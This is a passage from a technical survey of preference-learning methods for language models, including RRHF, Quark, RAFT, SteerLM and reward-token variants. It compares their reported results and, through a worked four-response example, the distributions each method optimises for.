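| Alpaca | Own samples | −1.18 | −1.02 | −1.08 |
| Alpaca | Both | −1.18 | −0.95 | −1.02 |
| LLaMA | Dataset replies | −1.89 | −1.28 | −1.31 |
| LLaMA | Both | −1.89 | −1.27 | −1.34 |
| Alpaca + SFT | Dataset replies | −1.46 | −1.28 | −1.31 |
| Alpaca + SFT | Both | −1.46 | −1.11 | −1.19 |

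The same reward model ranked the training candidates and scored the test responses, so these figures measure how well RRHF fits that model. They don't directly measure how much people would like the responses.

All three models ended at −1.31 when they learned from only the two dataset replies. That was a large improvement for LLaMA, but Alpaca got worse. The reward model gave the human-preferred replies an average of −1.24 on the test prompts, below the −1.18 that Alpaca scored before any training on HH. This also explains why SFT on those replies had lowered Alpaca's reward to −1.46.

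Alpaca's own samples were more useful, and adding the dataset replies helped a little more. The best result, −1.02, was about the same as PPO's. Yuan and colleagues saw a similar benefit when they trained GPT-2 to complete film reviews positively. Adding the reviews' original endings to the model's own completions as candidates raised the average reward from 0.799 to 0.861.

LLaMA gained nothing from its own diverse samples, because they were mostly poor. Adding them raised the average reward of the best candidate by only 0.01. Ordinary beam search worked slightly better, with a final reward of −1.27.

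### Learning from the best of n

In every row of the table, the trained model's average reward is within 0.08 of the average reward of the best candidates. Yuan and colleagues conclude that RRHF in effect learns from best-of-n.

The match is less impressive given the starting point. With both kinds of candidates, Alpaca began only 0.23 below its best candidates, and training closed about 70% of that gap. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, RAFT closed a little over half of a gap of 2.6, though with a different reward model and eight varied samples per prompt. RRHF's gap was smaller partly because beam search yields similar candidates, and the best of six similar responses can't be much better than the rest.

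The gap widened over repeated rounds. After training Alpaca once, Yuan and colleagues used the new model to produce fresh candidates and trained again:

| Round | Best candidate | Reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.95 | −1.02 |
| 2 | −0.77 | −0.96 |
| 3 | −0.65 | −0.94 |

The best candidates' reward rose by 0.30 between the first round and the third, but the policy's rose by only 0.08. Some of this gap may come from how Yuan and colleagues measured reward. They cut test responses off at the end of the assistant's first turn but scored training candidates in full, so a candidate could gain reward from an imaginary next turn that would have been cut from a test response. Human judges also found the second round's gain small. In 100 comparisons between the first-round and second-round models, they called 92 ties and preferred the second-round model in the other 8.

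Each round used a fixed set of candidates. Yuan and colleagues also tried online sampling on the film reviews, but the policy began ending different reviews with the same sentence of praise.

### What the ranking loss adds

Yuan and colleagues tested whether the ranking loss was necessary by training Alpaca on the likelihood loss alone, with candidates from ordinary beam search and the dataset. This is close to a single round of RAFT with six candidates. It raised the reward from −1.18 to −1.14, while the full method reached −1.03. Imitating the best candidate therefore accounted for 0.04 of the improvement and the ranking loss for another 0.11.

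This result is the most direct evidence that the worse candidates are worth learning from. It comes from one model and one setting, without error bars, and it doesn't show whether more rounds or more varied samples would let RAFT catch up.

### The policy as a reward model

RRHF trains the policy to rank responses, so the trained policy can also judge responses it didn't write. To compare two responses, one calculates $p$ for each and picks the one with the higher value. Liu and colleagues had already used BRIO both to write summaries and to rank them. The summaries that their ranking-only model picked from BART's outputs had a ROUGE score of 47.28, slightly below the 47.78 of their best summary-writing model.

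Yuan and colleagues tested the idea on held-out HH pairs, counting how often each model scored the chosen reply above the rejected one:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| LLaMA | 45.09% |
| Alpaca | 45.13% |
| Alpaca after PPO | 46.03% |
| Alpaca after RRHF | 61.75% |
| The reward model that ranked RRHF's candidates | 68.49% |

LLaMA and Alpaca scored just under the 50% expected from guessing, so they slightly favoured the rejected replies. This hardly changed with PPO, which adjusts the probabilities of the policy's own samples and doesn't require the policy to rank replies from elsewhere. RRHF had trained on pairs of this kind, because every candidate set included a chosen and a rejected reply. This makes the comparison with PPO somewhat unequal.

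The policy learned most of the reward model's ability to rank responses. It was trained on the reward model's scores, not on human labels, so it would have been surprising if it had ranked them better than the reward model did. Someone who already has the reward model therefore gains little from using the policy as a weaker one. Using the policy this way would be more useful if people ranked the candidate responses directly, because RRHF would then train a reward model and a policy at the same time, as Yuan and colleagues point out.

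### Wombat: candidates from other models

Yuan and colleagues also used RRHF to build a general chatbot, Wombat, from candidates that mostly came from other models. They collected five responses to each of the 52,000 prompts in Alpaca's training data: two from ChatGPT, one from OpenAI's earlier text-davinci-003, one from LLaMA and one from Alpaca. ChatGPT also served as the reward model. It graded every response from 1 to 5 on relevance, correctness, coherence and safety, and the sum of the four grades was the reward. The software could read the grades for about 46,000 prompts. Training Alpaca on this data took four hours on eight GPUs.

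*Wombat* (GanjinZero, 2023), the notes that accompany RRHF's code, gives total scores for the model of the same name on a set of questions used earlier to test another chatbot, Vicuna. Wombat beat Alpaca by 616 to 567 and lost to ChatGPT by 548 to 669. It also beat a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on ChatGPT's responses to the same prompts, with no ranking, by 612 to 574. This last comparison is the most informative, because it suggests that ranking good responses against bad ones adds something to imitating the good ones. But Wombat had a head start, because it was trained from Alpaca, which had already been through one round of instruction training.

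ChatGPT graded its own responses alongside those of weaker models. If it favours its own style, Wombat will have learned that preference along with any real differences in quality. The 7-billion-parameter Wombat model also still made mistakes after this training. One sample answer placed wombats in New Zealand, where none live in the wild. When another prompt asked it to help a six-year-old work out 6 + 7 without giving the answer, it gave the answer immediately. In the model card, Alibaba DAMO Academy and Tsinghua University (2023) call Wombat a research prototype and rule out its use in production systems.

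## How does Quark use reward labels to steer what a model writes?

Quark trains the policy to imitate weak responses as well as better ones, whereas RRHF ranks the weak ones lower. In Quark, a *reward token* in the input marks each response's reward band.

Lu and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, developed Quark to remove unwanted behavior such as toxic language from pretrained models, rather than to build an assistant. In their main experiment they trained GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, on 85,000 sentence openings that tend to lead to toxic continuations. The reward ranged from 0 (toxic) to 1 (non-toxic) and came from the Perspective API, a Google service that rates how rude or disrespectful a comment is.

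A round of Quark has three steps:

1. Sample a continuation of every prompt, score it, and add it to a pool that also holds the samples from earlier rounds.
2. Sort the whole pool by reward and cut it into $Q$ bands of equal size ($Q = 5$ for toxicity).
3. Train the policy on examples from all the bands, with the reward token for each example's band in front of the prompt.

In the first round, the original GPT-2 generates samples without a reward token. In later rounds, the policy being trained generates them with the top band's token before every prompt, as the finished model does in use. The toxicity run had 16 rounds of sampling over 8,000 training steps, with 128 examples per step, and took about 100 GPU-hours.

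Because Quark sorts the pool again in every round, an old sample can move to a lower band. Suppose a continuation beats 85% of the first round's samples, which puts it in the top fifth. If the second round doubles the pool and half of the new samples are better, the continuation now beats only 67.5% of the pool and drops to the second-best band. The top token therefore represents better text as the pool improves. In the toxicity run, text from every band became less toxic during training, and higher bands remained less toxic than lower ones.

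### The loss

The reward tokens $b_1, \dots, b_Q$ are new entries in the model's vocabulary. Each has its own embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token inside the network, and training adjusts these embeddings along with the rest of the model. Writing $\mathcal{D}^q$ for the samples in band $q$, the objective is

$$\max_\theta \;\mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mathcal{U}\{1,\dots,Q\}}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}^q}\Big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, b_q) \;-\; \beta \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}, b_q)\big)\Big]$$

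The first term in Quark's loss is the ordinary likelihood loss, with one reward token added to the input. The second is a KL penalty that keeps the policy close to the original GPT-2, whichever reward token is used.

PPO usually estimates the KL penalty from the one token that the policy sampled at each position. Quark calculates it exactly by comparing the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose there are only three possible next tokens, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 while the policy gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The exact divergence is 0.03, but an estimate from a single token would be −0.15, 0.41 or 0, depending on the token. Quark's penalty is also part of the loss, so its gradient reaches the policy directly, whereas PPO subtracts its estimate from the reward. However, Quark has to run the reference model on every training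 example, which RAFT's basic version avoids.

### Where the idea came from

Quark borrows its labels from the Decision Transformer, a method for learning to act from recorded behaviour (*Decision Transformer*, 2021). Chen, Lu and colleagues trained a model on tasks such as Atari games to predict the next action from past states and actions, together with the *return*, the total reward still to come. To make the trained model play well, one gives it a high target return. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) describes the result as a family of policies, one for each target.

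Choosing a target return for the Decision Transformer can be awkward. According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), people generally start with a return above the theoretical maximum, which can't occur in the training data. Quark's bands avoid this problem because the top token always labels a fifth of the pool when $Q = 5$. Quark also collects new samples as it trains, while the Decision Transformer learns from a fixed dataset. And Quark uses a single reward for the finished response, so it doesn't need to update the target during generation.

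The other source was CTRL, a 2019 language model that learned to write in different styles according to *control codes* at the start of the text. Quark's reward tokens work the same way, except that the text labelled with each token changes from round to round.

### Bands across the whole pool

RAFT and RRHF compare responses to the same prompt. Quark compares every response in the pool with every other, so a response's band depends partly on how easy its prompt is. Consider five continuations of an easy prompt ("The train leaves at") and five of a hard one ("I can't believe the people of"). With invented rewards and $Q = 5$, a pool of these ten would look like this:

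| Band | Easy prompt | Hard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (top) | 0.99, 0.98 | – |
| 4 | 0.97, 0.96 | – |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 2 | – | 0.75, 0.60 |
| 1 | – | 0.40, 0.10 |

The best continuation of the hard prompt falls in the same band as the worst continuation of the easy one. Training never pairs the hard prompt with the top token, but that is the input the policy gets when someone uses the model, so it has to generalise from easy prompts. If Quark cut the bands within each prompt, the hard prompt's best continuation, which scored 0.90, would be in the top band.

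This may not matter much for toxicity, because a score of 0.90 means roughly the same thing after any prompt. It matters more with reward models trained on human comparisons, whose scores may not be comparable across prompts. Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, when they used Quark to train a 6-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. They switched to bands within each prompt and "found that this was crucial for training", but they give no results for the pool-wide version.

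Sorting responses into reward bands separately for each prompt requires many more samples. Quark draws one response per prompt in each round, so in the first round there is no other response to the same prompt to compare it with. Abadal Lloret and colleagues drew 96 summaries of each post and trained on ten, two from each of five bands.

### Which parts matter?

Quark did somewhat better than PPO on toxicity and sentiment, and Lu and colleagues then changed parts of the method to see which ones were responsible. They generated 25 continuations of each validation prompt. *Average maximum toxicity* is the score of the most toxic of the 25, averaged over prompts, with higher scores meaning more toxic text. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the text is to a larger GPT-2 model, which is a rough guide to fluency. Variety is the number of distinct three-word sequences relative to the length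 of the text.

| Sampling during training | Bands trained on | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top token (standard Quark) | All | 0.194 | 12.72 | 0.83 |
| Random tokens | All | 0.286 | 12.40 | 0.84 |
| Original GPT-2 | All | 0.291 | 12.53 | 0.80 |
| Top token | Top only | 0.115 | 21.92 | 0.66 |
| No tokens anywhere | Top only | 0.263 | 14.19 | 0.77 |

Before training, GPT-2 scored 0.527 on the test prompts, so every version improved on it. Sampling with random reward tokens lost much of the benefit and was hardly better than taking all the samples from the original GPT-2. Quark depends on generating better text than it already has, and it is most likely to do so when conditioned on the top token.

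Training on the top band alone made the model less toxic but much worse at writing. The *toxicity probability*, the share of prompts where at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic, fell from 0.035 to 0.014. But perplexity rose from 12.72 to 21.92, and variety in two-word sequences fell from 0.79 to 0.43. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the top band. The lower bands evidently helped to keep the model fluent when data was limited, although with unlimited data they shouldn't affect what the policy learns to write under the top token, because their examples have different tokens.

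The method in the last row of the table is close to RAFT, since the model imitates the best fifth of the pool. It was clearly worse than standard Quark at reducing toxicity, but it is unclear why its results also differ so much from those in the row above. If every training example starts with the top token, the token carries no information, and removing it should make little difference. Lu and colleagues don't explain the gap and report no error bars, so this is weak evidence that labels beat filtering.

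Changing the KL penalty had less effect. Perplexity was 12.72 with the exact penalty, 13.29 with no penalty and 13.86 with the single-token estimate, while toxicity probability stayed between 0.031 and 0.038. Raising $\beta$ above its usual value of 0.05 made the text more fluent and slightly more toxic. Abadal Lloret and colleagues found the penalty more important in their toxicity experiment, where it kept the model from producing gibberish. They dropped it for summarisation and dialogue, possibly because those models had already been through SFT.

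Using more bands reduced toxicity but made the text slightly less fluent. The number of bands, $Q$, has much the same effect as $n$ in RAFT, because it determines how selective the top band is. If the rewards were normally distributed, the top fifth of the pool would average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean and the top tenth about 1.75. Sampling more often also reduced toxicity and made the text more varied, even with the same number of training steps.

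Training on all the bands also teaches the policy to write toxic text when the input contains the bottom token. Lu and colleagues suggest deleting the embeddings of the low bands' tokens before releasing a model. They expect this to make the behaviour less likely but not to eliminate it.

### Repetition

Small language models often get stuck repeating a phrase, especially when each new token is always the most likely one. Lu and colleagues used Quark to reduce this repetition in the smallest GPT-2 after fine-tuning it on Wikipedia articles. The reward was higher for texts that repeated fewer word sequences, and they sorted the samples into eight bands by reward. They generated half of the training samples by always picking the most likely token, so that the pool would contain plenty of repetitive text.

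They compared Quark with *unlikelihood training*, which adds a loss term that directly lowers the probability of unwanted tokens. The table shows the share of two-word sequences that were repeats, and human ratings of overall quality out of 5:

| Training | Repeated sequences | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69% | 1.96 |
| Quark | 40% | 2.77 |
| Unlikelihood | 24% | 3.00 |
| Quark and unlikelihood | 19% | 3.87 |

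Real Wikipedia text received a rating of 4.07. Unlikelihood training alone beat Quark alone, probably because unlikelihood training can penalise repetition at the token where it happens, while Quark only gets a score for the whole text. Adding Quark to unlikelihood training still improved the ratings considerably.

### Labels in pretraining and SteerLM

Quark adds labels after a model has learned to write. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) adds them during pretraining, putting a "good" token before each sentence or line whose reward reaches a threshold and a "bad" token before the rest. This somewhat reduced general ability, perhaps because ordinary text contains no such tokens. Leaving some sentences unlabelled probably reduces the problem. Adding the tokens later, during fine-tuning, noticeably reduced both ability and alignment for the first 100 million tokens.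 The fine-tuning runs lasted 1.6 billion tokens, according to the thesis version, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024).

NVIDIA's SteerLM uses several labels at once. In the version that *HelpSteer* (2023) describes, a separate model learns from human ratings to score responses from 0 to 4 on nine attributes. It scores the responses in existing datasets, and the main model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, learns to write each response from the prompt and the response's scores. The scores are ordinary text, such as "helpfulness:4,correctness:4,toxicity:0", an example from *NeMo-Aligner* (2024). Users can therefore ask for a response that is both helpful and non-toxic, whereas Quark would need the two qualities combined into one reward first.

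The original SteerLM doesn't sample from the policy during training, so training never checks whether a response generated for helpfulness 4 actually merits that score. *HelpSteer2* (2024) addresses this with SteerLM 2.0, which samples several responses from the trained model and uses a KL loss to bring the policy closer to the distribution that the attribute scores imply.

### Words in place of tokens

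A new reward token means nothing to the model before training. In a method called ALT, Abadal Lloret and colleagues replaced these tokens with words the model had already learned. For toxicity, they kept Quark's five bands and labelled them from "very toxic" to "nontoxic". ALT's average maximum toxicity was 0.082, compared with 0.148 for Quark. ALT had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained and tested with the 2023 version of the Perspective API, while Quark was trained with the 2022 version. The same Quark model had scored 0.196 on the 2022 version.

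The summarisation experiment is a fairer test because ALT and Quark used the same reward model and both assigned bands within each prompt. GPT-4 chose ALT's summaries over a PPO-trained model's 50% of the time, compared with 36% for Quark's.

On the HH dataset, Abadal Lloret and colleagues had GPT-3.5 label responses from a 2.8-billion-parameter model as "Harmful" or as harmless with one of three levels of helpfulness. After training, the model gave half as many harmful responses and 49% more that were harmless and very helpful. A version that used SteerLM-style numbers instead of words as labels also became less harmful, but partly by refusing to answer or changing the subject.

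ALT failed when GPT-3.5 wrote free-form feedback on summaries instead of choosing from a short list, because the feedback was inconsistent and sometimes contradicted itself about the same summary. A year later, *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported more success with Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and feedback from GPT-5-nano. Its method resembles Quark, with written reviews in place of bands. The model first learns to produce its own past responses from the reviews they received. It then samples new responses with a positive review in the input, gets new reviews of them, and trains again.

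The model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 27.0% to 38.7%, about the same as GRPO's 38.4%. Training on bad responses did not stop the model from writing good ones. On one benchmark, it was right 68.5% of the time when the input contained a positive review and 17.1% of the time when it contained a negative one.

Luo and colleagues had to remove reviews that praised responses for being concise. When these reviews were included as targets, the model wrote shorter responses, received more praise for concision, and trained on the shorter responses, until training became unstable. The same loop could occur in Quark if the reward favoured short text. A model trained on written feedback can also learn to follow criticism even when the criticism is wrong, according to *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

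### Labels for robots

Labels are also used to train robots. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, introduced RECAP, a method for training a model that controls robot arms from camera images and written instructions. During training, the input includes the text "Advantage: positive" if an action led to a better outcome than a value model had predicted from that situation, by a margin that varies with the task. Otherwise, it includes "Advantage: negative".

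This accounts for some prompts being harder than others, because a good move in a difficult situation gets a positive label even if the robot is still likely to fail. But it requires a value model, which Quark was designed to avoid.

Amin and colleagues chose labels over PPO because PPO needs exact probabilities, which their model doesn't give for the movements it generates. They also considered giving better actions more weight in training, but this would have largely ignored the poor ones, while their method, RECAP, learns from both. On some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso, RECAP more than doubled the number completed per hour. It also outperformed a version of PPO trained on the same robot data.

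Later papers have built on RECAP or compared their methods with it. *ExToken* (2026) describes RECAP as training one policy to act both with and without the label. *RePO-VLA* (2026) compares a different robot-training method with a reproduction of RECAP's labelling component, but the two methods learned from different kinds of failure, and the comparison doesn't establish which is better.

### Combining labels with GRPO

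Reward tokens can also help reinforcement learning. Because GRPO compares attempts at the same task, the model learns nothing when all of them succeed or all fail. This often happens after SFT on perfect examples, because the model then makes nearly the same attempt every time. *RC-GRPO* (Zhong, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses reward tokens to make the attempts differ. It first trains a model on successful and failed attempts, each labelled with a high-reward or low-reward token. During GRPO, it gives each attempt one of the two tokens at random.

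If a share $p$ of the attempts get the high-reward token, and the success rates under the two tokens differ by at least $\epsilon$, then the expected variance of the rewards among $n$ attempts is at least

$$\frac{n-1}{n}\,p(1-p)\,\epsilon^2$$

With eight attempts, an even split of tokens and success rates of 80% and 20%, this is about 0.08. The variance would be zero if all eight attempts had the same result.

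Zhong and colleagues tested the method on tasks that require a model to use software tools over several turns:

| Training before GRPO | Random tokens during GRPO | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | No | 48.75% | 35.00% |
| SFT | Yes | 46.25% | 35.00% |
| Labelled successes and failures | No | 73.75% | 46.25% |
| Labelled successes and failures | Yes | 85.00% | 48.75% |

Most of the improvement came from the labelled training before GRPO. Random tokens helped only after that training, because without it the model had not learned to behave differently under each token. The percentages are consistent with a test of just 80 tasks, which would make the extra gain from random tokens nine tasks for Qwen and two for LLaMA.

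Random tokens made Quark worse because Quark imitates its samples, so the samples need to keep improving. GRPO can also learn from a failed attempt by contrasting it with a successful one. When using the trained model, though, Zhong and colleagues always supply the high-reward token, as Quark does.

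## What objective does each method optimise?

PPO, RAFT, Quark and RRHF can optimise for different results even when they start from the same model and use the same reward function. This comparison assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses, samples are unlimited, and each method reaches the optimum of its own objective. Real training falls well short of these conditions, but the ideal case shows the direction in which each method moves the policy.

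Suppose also that a prompt has only four possible responses, each one token long:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 |
| D | 0.1 | 3 |

The reference model prefers the worst response and has an average reward of 1.0.

### The target of KL-penalised reinforcement learning

PPO tries to maximise expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. The policy that does this best is

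$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. With $\beta = 1$, the exponential multiplies the reference probabilities of A to D by 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. After normalising, they are 0.085, 0.173, 0.314 and 0.427. The average reward is 2.08 and the KL divergence from the reference model is 0.54.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves this by rewriting the objective:

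$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The term $\beta \log Z$ is the same for every policy, and the last KL divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. KL-penalised reinforcement learning therefore trains the policy to match a fixed distribution, and once the policy reaches it, further training cannot improve the objective. How far this distribution is from the starting policy depends on $\beta$. In the example, $\beta = 0.1$ would put more than 99.9% of the probability on D, while $\beta = 10$ would put only 12% on it.

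### The target of one RAFT round

In its first round, RAFT imitates the best of $n$ samples from the reference model. With $n = 4$, the winner is C or worse if none of the four samples is D, which has probability $0.9^4 = 0.656$. It is B or worse with probability $0.7^4 = 0.240$. The winner is therefore C with probability $0.656 - 0.240 = 0.416$. The general formula, from Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, is

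$$\pi^{(n)}(y \mid x) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

where $F(y)$ is the probability that a sample from the reference model scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ is the probability that it scores strictly lower.

In each round, RAFT trains on only the highest-reward sample for each prompt. A policy that fitted this data perfectly would memorise those samples. The best-of-$n$ distribution is the target only on average, over many draws or over many similar prompts that the model treats alike.

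Best-of-4 gives A to D probabilities of 0.026, 0.215, 0.416 and 0.344. The average reward is again 2.08, and the KL divergence is slightly higher at 0.59. Under PPO's objective with $\beta = 1$, best-of-4 scores 1.49, which is close to the best possible policy's 1.55. The reference model scores 1.00.

The two distributions still differ in shape. Best-of-4 makes A much rarer than reinforcement learning does, but also gives D less probability. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) explains this by showing that best-of-$n$ also solves a KL-penalised problem, with $\beta = 1/(n-1)$ and a different reward. Apart from a correction for repeated samples, that reward is $\log F(y)$, the logarithm of the response's rank among the reference model's samples. In the example, reinforcement learning with $\beta = 1$ would produce the best-of-4 distribution if the rewards were 0, 2.4, 3.5 and 4.0.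 The reward gap between A and B is nearly five times the gap between C and D, so best-of-$n$ works mainly by avoiding bad responses.

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) compares the two formulas for continuous rewards, where the best-of-$n$ density relative to the reference is $nF^{n-1}$. Setting this equal to the exponential formula shows that the two can match exactly when rewards have a maximum and the responses' shortfall from it follows an exponential distribution. For other reward distributions, best-of-$n$ and KL-penalised reinforcement learning have different targets for any choice of $n$ and $\beta$, apart from special cases.

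Best-of-$n$ is closer to maximising the *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which its response beats one from the reference model. *Faster WIND* (2024) reports that, for a small KL penalty and a suitable $n$, best-of-$n$ approximately maximises the win rate minus that penalty. Beirami and colleagues prove that its win rate cannot exceed $n/(n+1)$. For $n = 4$ the limit is 80%, and the example reaches 78% if ties count as half a win.

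As $n$ grows, almost every batch contains a D, and best-of-$n$ always picks it, so the probability of D approaches 1. The reinforcement-learning target $\pi^*$ gives D a probability of 0.427, so Krishnamurthy's claim that the selected responses approach $\pi^*$ is wrong as stated. The claim would hold if one picked the winner at random, with each candidate's chance proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. This is soft best-of-$n$, which *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) connects to the exponential formula. RAFT uses ordinary best-of-$n$.

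### How far best-of-n moves the policy

Papers often give the KL divergence between best-of-$n$ and the reference model as

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

We can derive the KL divergence of best-of-$n$ sampling from the reference model by replacing each response with its reward rank $u$, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the reference model. The best of $n$ samples has density $nu^{n-1}$, and the KL divergence is the average of $\log n + (n-1)\log u$ under this density. Since the average of $\log u$ is $-1/n$, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which depends on $n$ but not on the actual rewards. It is 1.20 for $n = 8$ and 2.50 for $n = 32$.

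Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is only an upper bound, because it assumes that no response comes up twice. If there are only two equally likely responses, the KL divergence cannot exceed $\log 2 = 0.69$, but the formula keeps growing with $n$. In the four-response example, the formula gives 0.64 and the true value is 0.59. The error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the most likely response. The formula is accurate for long, open-ended answers, where any particular wording is very unlikely, but can be far too high for short answers or a model that nearly always gives the same response.

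### Repeated rounds of RAFT

One exact round changes the probability that a response scores no higher than $y$ from $F(y)$ to $F(y)^n$. The next round raises this to the power $n$ again. As Sessa and colleagues point out, $m$ exact rounds of best-of-$n$ are therefore equivalent to one round of best-of-$n^m$.

Two rounds with $n = 4$ therefore amount to best-of-16. D now has a probability of 0.81, the average reward is 2.81 and the KL divergence is 1.68. After a third round, D's probability is 0.999. Unlike PPO, RAFT has no equilibrium before this point, so the only way to limit the drift is to stop early.

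Real rounds achieve far less than exact ones. Fifteen exact rounds with $n = 8$ would be equivalent to best-of-35-trillion sampling, at a KL divergence of up to 30. After at least that many real rounds, the policy that Dong and colleagues trained still fell short of best-of-8 from the SFT model. Each round used only a small batch of prompts, and any effect on other prompts had to come from generalisation. Settings such as the learning rate and the number of rounds therefore limit how far the policy moves from the SFT model, as $\beta$ does in PPO.

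RAFT's optional KL term gives it, in theory, the same fixed point as PPO. With this term, RAFT ranks responses by $r - \beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. If the policy reached PPO's target $\pi^*$, this adjusted reward would be the same for every response, so best-of-$n$ would choose at random among ties and leave the policy unchanged.

However, exact rounds would overshoot the target. In the example with $\beta = 1$, the first round makes A so rare that its adjusted reward becomes the highest of the four, followed by D's. The next round raises D to 0.74, well above its target of 0.427. Smaller steps should reduce the overshoot.

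### The target of Quark's top token

For Quark, the distribution that matters in use is the one under the top band's token. For a given prefix, let $p_{\text{top}}(v)$ be the share of top-band samples in which the next token is $v$. Leaving out terms that don't depend on the policy, the objective from Lu and colleagues becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_v \big[\,p_{\text{top}}(v) + \beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)\,\big]\log \pi(v) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi(v) = \frac{p_{\text{top}}(v) + \beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)}{1+\beta}$$

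The target is a mixture of the top band and the reference model, in the ratio 1 to $\beta$.

If the pool contains only first-round samples for the example prompt and $Q = 5$, the top fifth consists of all the Ds, which make up 10% of the pool, and half of the Cs. The band is therefore half C and half D. With $\beta = 0.05$, the mixture gives A to D probabilities of 0.019, 0.014, 0.486 and 0.481. A is slightly more likely than B, despite its lower reward, because their probabilities come only from the reference model, which favours A.

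In the next round, the pool holds equal numbers of old and new samples, and 29% of them are D. The top band now contains only D, and the target gives D a probability of 0.957. Further rounds don't change that probability. Each of the other three responses keeps about 5% of its reference probability, whereas in RAFT those probabilities shrink towards zero.

For longer responses, the mixing happens at every token, as if the model took each token from the reference model with probability $0.05/1.05$, or 4.8%, and from the top band otherwise. Over 20 tokens, the probability of taking at least one from the reference model is 62%. Often this makes no difference, because the top band would have supplied the same token. But if the resulting prefix never occurs in the top band, training under the top token gave the model no examples of how to continue it, so the model has to generalise.

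### RRHF has no single target

RRHF's ranking loss is zero for every distribution in which none of the four responses is more probable than one with a higher reward. These distributions include a policy that gives each response a probability of 0.25, with an average reward of 1.5, and a policy that always answers D, with an average reward of 3. RRHF relies on the likelihood loss to choose among them, and that loss depends on where the candidates come from.

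If every set of candidates contained all four responses, D would always be the best, and the optimum would be to answer D every time. If the candidates are instead four fresh samples from the reference model, the likelihood loss alone would lead to the best-of-4 distribution, which gives C a higher probability than D (0.416 against 0.344). Because D is the better response, the ranking loss shifts probability from C to D until both are at 0.380. It stops there because Yuan and colleagues left out the margin.

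When the candidates come from people or other models, RRHF can also aim at responses that the reference model would almost never produce.

Yuan and colleagues argue that RRHF needs no KL term because it draws its samples before training, when the policy and the reference model are identical. This is a good reason not to adjust the ranking of the candidates, but sampling before training does not limit how far the policy moves once training begins.

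The table collects the results:

| Method | A | B | C | D | Average reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 1.00 | 0 |
| KL-penalised RL, $\beta = 1$ | 0.085 | 0.173 | 0.314 | 0.427 | 2.08 | 0.54 |
| RAFT, one round, $n = 4$ | 0.026 | 0.215 | 0.416 | 0.344 | 2.08 | 0.59 |
| RAFT, two rounds, $n = 4$ | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.182 | 0.815 | 2.81 | 1.68 |
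| Quark, first round, $Q = 5$, $\beta = 0.05$ | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.486 | 0.481 | 2.43 | 1.08 |
| RRHF, four reference samples | 0.026 | 0.215 | 0.380 | 0.380 | 2.11 | 0.61 |

The higher averages come with a larger KL divergence, so the table doesn't show that one method is better than another. A smaller $\beta$ would also raise the average for reinforcement learning.

### Reward size and variety

If the reward for D were 30 instead of 3, reinforcement learning with $\beta = 1$ would put almost all the probability on D. The targets of RAFT, RRHF and Quark wouldn't change, because they depend only on the order of the rewards. This protects them from a reward model that occasionally gives a good response a far too high score, but not from one that ranks a bad response first.

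Ignoring the size of reward differences is a disadvantage when the differences are tiny. With rewards of 0, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003, reinforcement learning would barely change the policy, while RRHF, RAFT and Quark would change it as much as they would with larger differences.

This also affects variety. All the targets keep the reference model's proportions between responses with exactly equal rewards, if ties are broken at random. But a reward model rarely gives two different texts exactly the same score. Suppose C is really two wordings of the same answer, C1 and C2, each with a reference probability of 0.1, and the reward model scores them 2.00 and 2.01. A person would see no difference in quality. Their shares of C's probability would be:

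| Method | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|
| KL-penalised RL, $\beta = 1$ | 49.8% | 50.2% |
| RAFT, one round, $n = 4$ | 41% | 59% |
| RAFT, two rounds, $n = 4$ | 14% | 86% |
| Quark, first round | 1% | 99% |

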